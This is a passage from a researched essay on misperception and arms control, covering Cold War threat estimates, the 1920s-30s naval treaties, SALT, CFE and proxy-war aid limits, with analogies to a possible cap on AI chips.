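If each side had felt entitled to 55 instead of 60, both would have taken the equal split. Bargaining fails because the two sides' expectations add up to too much, and politicians help create those expectations by promising their voters victory in the race.

### What each superpower thought the other wanted

Theorists often described the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cut back. The psychologist Scott Plous suspected that both sides would have preferred to disarm together, but that each misread the other. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators and people standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed public statements from both countries. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*,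 added surveys of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, whose members estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted.

He called the result a perceptual dilemma. Each side likes mutual reductions best and fears disarming alone most, but thinks the other side would most like to arm alone. A government with these preferences might score mutual cuts at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and disarming alone at 1. It should cut if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to cut too. But if it believes the rival prefers arming alone to mutual cuts, it will expect the rival to arm and will do the same. The rival then takes this as confirmation of its own suspicions.

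Reassurance alone can be enough in a perceptual dilemma, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that felt sure the other would disarm would still prefer to arm. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) compared a strategy of matching the other side's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. Starting with unconditional cooperation drew more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1993) suggested that governments could solve the perceptual dilemma with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

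The weak point in this research is that Plous relied on what people said. Senators have good reasons to say they prefer mutual disarmament, whatever they would do in office, and people standing in for Soviet leaders may not answer as those leaders would. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* compares official positions with declassified documents. By May 1955 the two superpowers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the documents suggest that the United States did not want one then. Anyone in Moscow who doubted American sincerity in 1955 was probably right, and reassurance would not have produced a treaty. Plous may still be correct about the 1980s, since he argued that preferences had changed since earlier decades.

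### Hitting back harder than intended

Mistakes about force can arise even without mistrust. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor started each trial by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five sheets of office paper. The researchers told each participant to press back with the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 percent at each turn. After eight turns it had grown by 3.2 newtons, to about fourteen times the starting level.

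The team then tested twelve more people individually. A motor pressed on a participant's finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with the other hand. Participants consistently pressed too hard, probably because the brain predicts and weakens the sensations caused by their own movements, so a force they produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. When participants controlled the motor with a joystick, they matched the original force much more accurately. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* describes the same difference between pressing directly and using a joystick or slider.

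Writers on arms races sometimes use this experiment to explain why rivals escalate, but the joystick result counts against a direct comparison because governments also act through instruments. A minister who orders 100,000 chips doesn't judge the size of the order by touch, and no known process in a ministry makes the country's own actions seem half as large as they are. The experiment does show that two people can both follow an instruction to be fair, escalate rapidly, and each honestly believe that the other is to blame, but it would take evidence from governments to show whether governments do the same.

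The other experiments raise the same problem to a lesser degree. The pedestrians had a few moments to judge an arms plan and knew little except who had proposed it. A government has specialists who can study each clause for months, so they should need to rely less on the source. But specialists may share their department's assumptions, and a junior analyst who defends a rival's proposal may damage their own career. The experiments are more directly relevant to voters and legislators, who have to judge a treaty quickly and can block it. The experiments show that these biases exist, but not how large they would be in a negotiation over chips.

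### Bombers, missiles and later counts

The Cold War is a better test of whether governments overestimate their rivals, because later evidence revealed much of what the Soviet Union really had. In the mid-1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap". Intelligence estimates projected several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, but the Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200. Part of the alarm came from a 1955 air display in Moscow, where the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past the stands more than once. Photographs from American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped end the scare.

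A "missile gap" soon replaced it. In late 1957, American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready within a few years. By September 1961, with satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now commonly say it had four. *A perilous sense of security* finds no missile gap at any point between 1957 and 1982, because the American missile force was dominant for many years after 1957. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles from 1969 on, but the United States still had more strategic nuclear weapons in total. So even after alarm over the missile gap faded, a pessimist on either side could find a true statistic that put the other ahead.

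Mistrust was only one cause of these errors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, so American analysts were partly believing what he wanted them to. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. All three services distrusted the same enemy, so something other than mistrust must explain why their estimates differed.

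### How a rival's forces grow when priced at home

To compare forces with very different components, the CIA calculated what it would cost in dollars to reproduce Soviet defence activities in the United States. This method has a known bias. In a simple example, Country A has 1 million soldiers and 2,000 aircraft, while Country B has 2 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft. A soldier costs $40,000 a year in A and 10,000 roubles in B. An aircraft costs $20 million in A and 20 million roubles in B.

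| | Soldiers | Aircraft | Cost at A's prices | Cost at B's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's forces | 1 million | 2,000 | $80 billion | 50 billion roubles |
| B's forces | 2 million | 1,000 | $100 billion | 40 billion roubles |

A and B each find the other 25 percent ahead when they value both forces at their own prices, and both have counted correctly. Each country buys more of what is cheap at home, so its forces look expensive at the prices of a country where those things cost more. If an American valued millions of Soviet conscripts at American wages, the total would be enormous, and a pay rise for American soldiers would make the Soviet army appear bigger.

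By the late 1970s the CIA estimated that Soviet defence activities, priced in dollars, cost about 50 percent more than American ones. Priced in roubles, the Soviet lead was smaller, as the example would suggest. If the rouble figures were right, the choice of prices explains only part of the difference. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that they were wrong because the CIA had understated what it would have cost the Soviet Union to build advanced American equipment, some of which the Soviets could hardly have built.

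The cost estimates were also easy to misread. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet defence cost in roubles because it had decided that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, not because it had discovered twice as many weapons. The change made the Soviet economy look weaker but gave the impression of a greater military effort. Analysts who try to cost a rival's computing power could make similar errors. A country with cheap electricity and a shortage of good chips will run many slow, power-hungry ones, and anyone who prices its electricity at foreign rates will overestimate how much computing it gets.

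### When governments underestimate

Governments have also made large underestimates. More mistrust would have given Western governments a better estimate of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth about the leak, but Western governments did not grasp how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

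Western analysts probably also underestimated the Soviet nuclear arsenal. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said it had peaked at about 45,000 warheads in 1986, well above most Western estimates. Some later independent estimates give a peak nearer 40,000, still higher than analysts had generally believed. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers but could not count warheads in storage.

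The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American defence secretaries had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles during the 1960s. Those predictions came just after the missile gap had turned out to be false, so analysts may have overcorrected. *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) also disputes the popular account of the Cold War as a "mindless" race in which each side's weapons provoked the other's. If that is right, overestimating the Soviet Union can't be the main reason the United States armed. But the bomber and missile estimates would still have been inaccurate, and both sides might still have accepted a limit if they had known the true figures.

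Research on the origins of wars finds that states can underestimate their opponents. Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) argues that wars usually begin when the two sides disagree about their relative strength, and that both often expect to win, which scholars call mutual optimism. In August 1941, seven weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the German army's chief of staff wrote in his diary that he had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Nazi leadership hated and distrusted the Soviet Union, but its contempt led it to see the country as weak. *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), a laboratory study by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, found that players tended to expect better results than they got, and that the more confident ones were more likely to attack without provocation.

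Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that psychological biases tend to push leaders towards hawkish choices. This helps explain how mutual optimism can coexist with inflated threats, since a leader can exaggerate a rival's hostility and stock of weapons while also exaggerating the chance of beating it. A government might similarly overestimate how many chips its rival has and still feel sure that its own engineers will win the race. The overestimate makes the rival look dangerous. Confidence in its engineers raises what the government expects from an unrestricted race and makes its own chips seem more valuable than they are, so any cut in them looks like a larger sacrifice.

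### When each error is likelier

Analysts are most likely to overestimate a rival's input when they know that a programme exists but can't count its products, especially if the rival is boasting and some department at home would gain from the alarm. The bomber and missile gaps both fit this description, and both shrank once aircraft and satellites could photograph the bases. Underestimates are more likely when a rival has good reason to hide an entire programme, such as a treaty that bans it, or when leaders despise the rival. A country under export controls may want to conceal the AI chips it has smuggled in and exaggerate the number it makes, so outside estimates of Chinese chip output could be wrong in either direction.

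A side is most likely to overrate its own concession when the chips it would give up are already in use and their owners have built plans around them. Chips that a government hasn't yet bought should be easier to give up, because not buying something feels less like a loss than switching off a working data centre. But this advantage disappears if leaders have already told the public to expect the purchase.

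Governments are most likely to discount a rival's promises when they can't observe the promised cuts and the rival has broken similar promises before. The Soviet biological programme shows that such doubt can be justified. Undeserved doubt is harder to correct than an inflated count of bombers, because a photograph can show how many aircraft are on a runway but not whether a government will keep its word for the next five years. Washington and Beijing would enter a chip cap with no record of complying with one, so each would have to judge the other by its conduct in other disputes.

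## How have negotiators limited forces they could not compare directly?

Governments have often signed limits without agreeing how strong their rivals were. They used something they could count as a proxy for strength, though it was usually a poor measure of military power. The poor fit hardly mattered in some negotiations but prevented agreement in others.

### Washington, 1921-22: battleships by the ton

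In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new battle fleets. The American government invited the naval powers to a conference, and its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, asked the navy for a "yardstick" to compare fleets. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, wanted to measure fleets by the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and proposed 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes kept the measure but proposed that everyone stop building at about half those levels. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

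Tonnage is a poor guide to how well a fleet fights. The General Board complained in 1925 that American battleships were slower than British ones and had shorter-ranged guns. It also thought equal fleets would leave Britain much stronger at sea, because Britain had bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships it could convert into cruisers. But tonnage was good enough for a deal because all three navies thought battleships decided wars, their battleships were broadly similar, and nobody could hide one.

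Negotiators still had to agree on what a ton was. In 1927 the British disclosed that they had been using a different definition, and that by the treaty's definition their capital ships came to about 604,000 tons. Such a definition had to be specific. The later London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, counts a submarine's crew, ammunition and stores toward its tonnage, but not its fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water.

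The main dispute in Washington was over Japan's share. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. Japanese planners estimated that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger at Japan's ratio of 10:7 and 67 percent stronger at Hughes's ratio of 5:3. The two proposals differed by 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, but officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war.

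The Americans had an advantage in this argument because they could read some of Japan's instructions. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Yardley's secret American codebreaking bureau in New York had decoded a telegram by 2 December that Tokyo had sent to its chief delegate on 28 November. It authorised him to accept 5:5:3 if pressed, because Tokyo wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America. He was to retreat in steps, from 7 to 6.5 and then to 6 to America's 10, and to ask for a freeze on Pacific bases in return for the last step. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

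In Fearon's model, a side that doesn't know its rival's minimum has to risk a refusal whenever it asks for more. Yardley's bureau removed most of that risk by telling Hughes what Tokyo would accept to avoid an unlimited building race. This was more useful to him than details of the Japanese fleet, about which the bureau told him nothing new.

Hughes might have got the same ratio without the telegram. *United States Cryptologic History* points out that Britain and the United States both demanded 5:5:3 and had strong positions, and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. By 7 December, a small-town New Zealand newspaper, the Hokitika Guardian, had carried a report that an advisory council in Tokyo had approved the ratio (*Washington Conference*, 1921). In return for its concession, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted scrapped, and the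 United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval facilities west of Hawaii. The General Board had opposed any such promise.

Japan also did better than its 60 percent suggests. It was the weakest of the three powers and would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race, and it scrapped far fewer ships than the others. *United States Cryptologic History* puts the real ratio later in the decade nearer to 5:4:3, with Britain ahead, because Congress declined to pay for all the ships the treaty permitted. But in 1931 Yardley published an account of his work, and the news that the Americans had been reading Tokyo's telegrams discredited the treaty in Japan, along with the Japanese liberals who had supported it.

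### Geneva, 1927: equal, but in what?

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and they scouted for the battle fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. At Geneva in 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan tried to limit their total cruiser tonnage but failed, even though Britain and the United States both said they accepted parity.

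The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted long-range cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain had plenty of bases and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns. Washington proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each country's cruisers. The British asked for at least seventy cruisers, which American officers calculated would total about 600,000 tons. The Americans eventually offered 400,000 tons, but they would not accept a special limit on heavy cruisers, the type they most wanted.

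Parity could not settle the dispute, because a low ceiling would leave Britain with too few ships for its trade routes and Congress would never pay to match a high one. The conference failed even though British codebreakers were reading the American and Japanese messages. Those messages could reveal each government's minimum terms, but the terms were still incompatible.

### London, 1930: the yardstick

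In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, who had represented the United States at Geneva, suggested a formula for valuing light cruisers against heavy ones. That April the American ambassador Hugh Gibson publicly proposed a system of "equivalent tonnage" that would take account of a ship's displacement, age and guns. The Americans never gave the British the values they used, but the simplest formula of this kind would be:

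equivalent tonnage = displacement × age factor × gun factor.

Jones put the gun factor at 1.00 for an 8-inch gun and 0.96 for a 6-inch gun. The smaller gun fired a lighter shell, but crews could load it by hand and fire it faster, and he thought the 6-inch gun was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He estimated that a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board estimated 50 percent.

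The gap between Jones's figures and the Board's was enough to upset a negotiation. Suppose Britain had 100,000 tons of twenty-year-old light cruisers. They would count as 57,600 tons with Jones's figures and 48,000 with the Board's age factor. The difference is almost exactly one new heavy cruiser, and nobody could determine by inspection which age factor was right. The Board itself disliked the yardstick, arguing that the age and gun factors were subjective and that plain tonnage was more dependable.

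In the summer of 1929 the British and American governments were trying to reach parity using a "yardstick" formula that one of them had never seen, but the talks still made progress. By September, Britain had come down to fifty cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, fifteen of them heavy. It would allow the Americans eighteen heavy cruisers, but the General Board wanted twenty-one. President Hoover summoned the Board to the White House. Secretary of State Henry Stimson later recalled that Jones dismissed the yardstick there as camouflage.

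The two sides settled the matter at the London conference in 1930 by trading heavy cruisers against light ones. The American delegation accepted eighteen heavy cruisers, and its plan added 35,000 tons of light cruisers to make up for the three it gave up. The final treaty also let the United States replace any of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers per ship. The two trades imply very different values for a light cruiser, and neither matches Jones's figure.

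| Source of the rate | Light-cruiser tons equal to 10,000 heavy-cruiser tons |
|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor | 10,417 |
| American plan, January 1930 | 11,667 |
| Option in the final treaty | 15,166 |

The treaty's figure makes sense only as part of the bargain. If the United States had swapped all three ships, its total would have been 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. The yardstick gave both governments a respectable reason to reopen talks after Geneva, and probably helped them see heavy and light cruisers as tradable, but it did not determine the final terms. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, takes a similar view in CSBA's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), quoting the historian Robert Kaufman's judgement that no formula was enough to produce the naval agreements, and that limits fail unless political relations also improve.

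Japan again wanted 70 percent, this time in cruisers and other smaller ships. A compromise let both sides claim success. The United States kept its right to eighteen heavy cruisers, which held Japan to about 60 percent on paper, but agreed to delay the last three until near the end of the treaty, so in practice Japan would have close to 70 percent while the treaty lasted. The British diplomat Robert Craigie devised this compromise, helped by intercepted messages that showed him what each side could accept.

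In his *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930), Hoover announced "the final abolition of competition in naval arms between the greatest naval powers." But the treaty depended on each navy's own declarations. According to *United States Cryptologic History*, Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about 33 percent heavier than declared, either because Japan cheated or because its designers were inexperienced. This error was larger than the differences in ratios that diplomats had argued over for months.

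### SALT: counting what satellites could see

The nuclear arsenals of the 1970s were even harder to compare than fleets. The Soviet Union relied mainly on large land-based missiles, while the United States put more of its weapons on submarines and bombers and was first to fit missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes). Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, without visiting its bases.

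The freeze left the United States with about 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 2,350. American negotiators could accept this because the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Senate was less comfortable with the gap and asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

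SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, with the ceiling falling to 2,250. The two governments also exchanged figures for their own forces, which Soviet negotiators had previously avoided doing.

| Declared in June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
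| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union led in this count, but the United States had several thousand more warheads. A third measure was throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry about eight tonnes and the American Minuteman III only about one. American critics of SALT wanted to limit throw-weight because they feared that the Soviet Union would eventually fill its big missiles with warheads. Soviet negotiators could answer that a bomber also carries a heavy load. Which side was ahead depended on the measure, and neither government had any reason to accept one that made it look stronger.

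The negotiators used counting rules instead of estimating each weapon's value. If a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, even if the missile inside carried only one. At two Soviet bases, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like those for a multiple-warhead type, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. SALT II also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested, which limited the SS-18 to ten warheads. Each side could follow the other's tests with radar and listening posts, so neither had to look inside a missile. A bomber counted as one, like a missile, regardless of what it carried.

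These rules were deliberately inaccurate, but both sides could apply them and get the same answer. They didn't settle whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which the Americans thought could reach the United States and the Soviets said was for use nearer home. SALT II left it out, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, separately promised not to build more than thirty a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries largely kept to it until 1986.

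Later treaties also used artificial counts. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 warheads but counted every bomber as carrying only one. As CSBA notes, both countries could therefore actually have more than 1,550.

### Central Europe: 150,000 missing soldiers

In October 1973 NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on mutual force reductions in central Europe. NATO proposed an equal ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops on each side. The Pact preferred cuts of similar size, which would have kept the existing balance. In 1976 the Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops in the area, roughly as many as NATO. Western intelligence estimated that it had about 150,000 more.

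| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | about 790,000 | about 90,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, its own figure | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, NATO's estimate | about 955,000 | about 255,000 |

The ceiling would have required cuts of nearly the same size from both sides according to the Pact's figures, but NATO's figures implied that the Pact would have to cut almost three times as many troops as NATO. Some of the difference may have come from definitions, since armies disagree about whether to count people such as construction troops, and some countries use civilians for jobs that soldiers do elsewhere. But the Pact would not provide enough detail for anyone to trace the gap to particular units.

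Satellites had made the missile deal possible, but they could not count soldiers in barracks. NATO insisted for years that the two sides agree on the starting figures before they cut anything. In December 1985 it dropped this demand and asked for regular inspections instead, which the Warsaw Pact would not accept in the form NATO wanted. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

A new negotiation opened the next month and produced the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) twenty months later. The treaty set limits by counting equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Each country declared its equipment by unit and site and had to admit inspectors to check the declarations.

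The alliances still disagreed about the starting numbers. In late 1988 NATO put the Pact's tanks at about 51,500 and its own at about 16,400. A few weeks later the Pact put its own at about 59,500 and NATO's at about 30,700. They were using different definitions, but both sets of figures showed that the Pact had far more tanks. Under an equal ceiling, the important number was how many tanks each side had left at the end, and inspectors could count those more easily than they could count soldiers.

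The failed talks had also proposed an equal ceiling, so the ceiling alone can't explain the success of CFE. Inspections and political change probably mattered more. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large one-sided cuts, and by the time the treaty was ready Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. The Soviet Union was giving up much of the rivalry that its tanks had supported. We can't tell whether the same design would have worked in 1976, but a Soviet government that refused inspections would not have signed it.

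### Did the limits just move the competition?

The Washington treaty limited battleships but let each navy build as many cruisers as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. By 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of the maximum size, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress had authorised. After the Geneva conference failed, the American programme grew to twenty-three. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. Japanese admirals saw heavy cruisers as "semi-capital" ships that could offset their 60 percent ratio.

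Navies would have built some cruisers anyway. Britain had trade routes to patrol, and all three countries had money to spare after they stopped building battleships. The size of the ships is stronger evidence that the treaty shaped the race. Most cruisers of the First World War had been much smaller, but after 1922 navies routinely built to the treaty's maximum size. In 1930 an American naval constructor, Captain Van Keuren, called the heavy cruiser "an artificial type" with too little armour, because so much of its weight went into speed and guns.

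The new race was smaller than the one it replaced, at least for the United States. Its twenty-three heavy cruisers totalled about 230,000 tons, while the unfinished battleships and battle cruisers that Hughes offered to scrap in 1921 would have totalled 618,000. So even if the treaty caused the whole American heavy-cruiser programme, it added a little over a third of the tonnage Hughes had offered to stop.

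The 1930 treaty limited the total tonnage of cruisers, but designers soon found another gap. Japan built light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced these with 8-inch guns, which turned the ships into heavy cruisers. Similarly, the 1972 SALT agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States could put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, or 1,650 in total, without building another silo. The Soviet Union followed, and both arsenals gained thousands of warheads during the decade. Before the CFE treaty took effect, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It also claimed that three army divisions now belonged to the navy and didn't count. Its treaty partners objected, and in 1991 Moscow agreed to make up for most of it.

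How much of an arms competition shifts to weapons that a treaty doesn't count depends on how well they can replace the ones it does. A cruiser could do only part of a battleship's job, whereas an extra warhead on an existing missile did almost everything a new missile would have done. SALT I therefore restrained destructive power much less than the Washington treaty restrained fleets.

### Did the limits mainly hurt those who kept them?

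Some critics think treaties of this kind reward whoever breaks them. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that when Japan left the naval system in 1934, the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted. The institute, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to talk about AI without signing anything, partly because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. *United States Cryptologic History* goes further, concluding that Britain, the United States and even Japan would have been better off if the Japanese navy had wrecked the London conference, because a naval race would have left Japan far below 60 percent and shown its leaders how weak they were.

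The Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, made a similar charge against SALT. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, it claimed that the Soviet Union was using arms control to "lull" the West while gaining nuclear superiority. But the United States was adding warheads throughout the SALT years and developing new bombers, submarines and cruise missiles, so the treaties can't have lulled it very much.

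Congress had not even paid for the fleet that the Washington treaty allowed, which casts doubt on the critics' assumption that the democracies would have built more ships without a treaty. Admiral William Pratt, the senior naval adviser at London, accepted higher Japanese ratios because he didn't expect Congress to fund a 5:3 ratio by 1936. Braisted judged that the London treaty may have helped the American navy most, because it made Japan stop or sharply cut its building while the United States caught up in cruisers. Japan also had to give two years' notice to withdraw, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Congress had voted in 1934 to build up to them.

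Japan lost the naval race that resumed after it left the treaty. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan's shipyards could not match, but the new ships would take years to finish. Japanese planners estimated that their navy would have about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 and only about 30 percent by 1944. Leaving the treaty had given Japan no lasting advantage, but its chances in a war were better in late 1941 than they would be later, and it attacked Pearl Harbor then.

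## What happened when outside powers tried to limit aid to opposing sides in a war?

The naval and nuclear treaties limited weapons that the signatories owned and commanded. When rivals arm opposite sides in somebody else's war, they hand weapons to people they don't control, which makes a limit harder to design and check.

The value of aid depends on who receives it. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast episode *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (2026), the American officer Matt Kuhlman said that a client may lack the training and maintenance to use advanced equipment. Wayne Eyre, a former head of Canada's armed forces, argued that morale matters more than equipment and that foreign support sustains both. A rival patron can't measure skill or morale. Other states can also replace whatever the patrons hold back, much as a third country can pass chips to a buyer under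 export controls. And patrons often send arms through neighbours, brokers or intelligence agencies so they can deny sending them.

Equal cuts may also have very unequal effects. Suppose one client makes most of its own ammunition and the other imports all of it. If both patrons stop all deliveries, they barely affect the first client and disarm the second within months.

### How rival patrons prolong a war

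Anderson (2016), in *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, studied wars in which different outside states give military aid to the government and the rebels at the same time, which he calls competitive intervention. He argues that these outside states often care more about not losing than about winning.

A patron wants its client to win, but if it sends more and better weapons, the rival patron can match them or go further. Matching leaves both spending more for no gain, and going further risks a direct war between the two. Each therefore gives enough to prevent its client's defeat but not enough for a decisive victory. In Angola, Soviet advisers stayed a few kilometres away from the Angolan units they were helping, and South African forces took care not to hit the advisers. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, the United States at first sent the rebels only weapons they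 could plausibly have captured from their enemies. It later broke this rule by supplying Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, but it sent limited numbers of an early version that Soviet aircraft could counter fairly easily.

These unwritten rules are a kind of reciprocal limit. They restrict the type of weapon or where foreigners operate, both of which the other patron can observe, but not the quantity of ordinary arms. They reduce the danger to the patrons but do nothing to end the war.

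Aid also changes the bargaining between the clients. On the podcast, Anderson said that it makes fighting cheaper for them, offsets each side's military advantages, and makes their relative strength harder to judge because much of the aid arrives secretly. The first effect narrows the bargaining range. In Fearon's example of two players dividing $100, the range was $40 wide because fighting would cost each player $20. If patrons pay $15 of each player's cost, the range shrinks to $10.

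Anderson found that competitive intervention is associated with a 50 percent lower chance that an ongoing war ends in any given period. For example, if a war had a 20 percent chance of ending each year, it would last five years on average and have an 11 percent chance of lasting more than ten. Halving the yearly chance to 10 percent would raise the average to ten years and the chance of lasting more than ten years to 35 percent.

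Competitive intervention occurred in about 40 percent of civil wars before 1990 and 20 percent afterwards, according to Anderson's data for 1946 to 2009, which Lacina (2025) reports in a review of his *Wars Without End*. Washington and Moscow armed opposite sides in 11 percent of the Cold War cases. In a 2019 article, summarised in Poliscidata's *How Intervention Fuels Civil Wars*, Anderson uses this decline to help explain why civil wars became rarer and shorter.

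Lacina doubts that the evidence fully supports the theory. If outsiders stop short of delivering victory because they fear a rival patron, then wars with only one patron should be the shortest. In Anderson's data, wars with no outside help end soonest, although the difference from wars with one patron isn't statistically significant. The wars most likely to attract rival patrons may also have been long anyway, and Lacina thinks statistics probably can't rule this out. If she is right, patrons who stopped their aid would shorten a war by less than the 50 percent figure suggests. Anderson's two main cases, Angola and Afghanistan, both involved nuclear-armed superpowers, so patrons with less to fear from each other may behave differently.

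### Spain, 1936-39: a ban that some signatories ignored

In July 1936 army officers rebelled against the elected government of the Spanish Republic. Germany and Italy soon sent aircraft to the rebels, whom General Francisco Franco came to lead. France and Britain feared that the war would spread, and in August they persuaded the other European powers to join a Non-Intervention Agreement, under which governments promised not to supply either side. Twenty-seven states eventually took part, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, and a committee in London supervised the agreement.

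Germany and Italy joined the agreement but kept sending arms, and later sent troops. In October the Soviet Union said it would not consider itself more bound by the agreement than the other members, and Soviet tanks and aircraft reached the Republic that month. All three governments stayed on the committee while breaking its main rule.

The committee introduced an inspection scheme in April 1937. Observers travelled on merchant ships bound for Spain and watched its land borders, while the British, French, German and Italian navies patrolled the coast. Germany and Italy, which were arming the rebels, watched much of the Republic's Mediterranean coast. The scheme did not cover aircraft, Spanish ships or ships from countries outside the agreement, so a supplier could fly its weapons in or ship them under an exempt flag.

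The naval patrols lasted in this form for about two months. On 29 May Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser *Deutschland* at Ibiza and killed 31 of its crew. German warships shelled the city of Almería two days later, killing about 20 civilians. By the end of June Germany and Italy had left the patrols for good. Portugal, which favoured the rebels, then stopped cooperating with the observers on its border.

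A narrower agreement, on submarine attacks, worked better. In the summer of 1937 Italian submarines secretly attacked ships heading for Republican ports. At a conference in Nyon, Switzerland, that September, Britain, France and several other states agreed that their navies would attack any submarine that sank neutral merchant ships. They blamed unnamed "pirates", so Italy could stop without admitting responsibility. The attacks soon fell sharply. The British and French navies could enforce this deal themselves, and unlike the arms ban, it did not require anyone to find hidden cargo.

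The arms ban hurt the Republic more than the rebels. As the recognised government, the Republic could normally have bought weapons abroad, and it had a large gold reserve to pay for them. Britain and France refused to sell, so it had to depend on the Soviet Union and on dealers who charged heavily for the risk. Polish officials, for example, disguised arms sales to the Republic as exports to other countries, mainly in Latin America. They sold about $40 million worth, much of it obsolete, at 20 to 30 percent above the usual price. The rebels had less money but could get modern weapons from Germany and Italy on credit.

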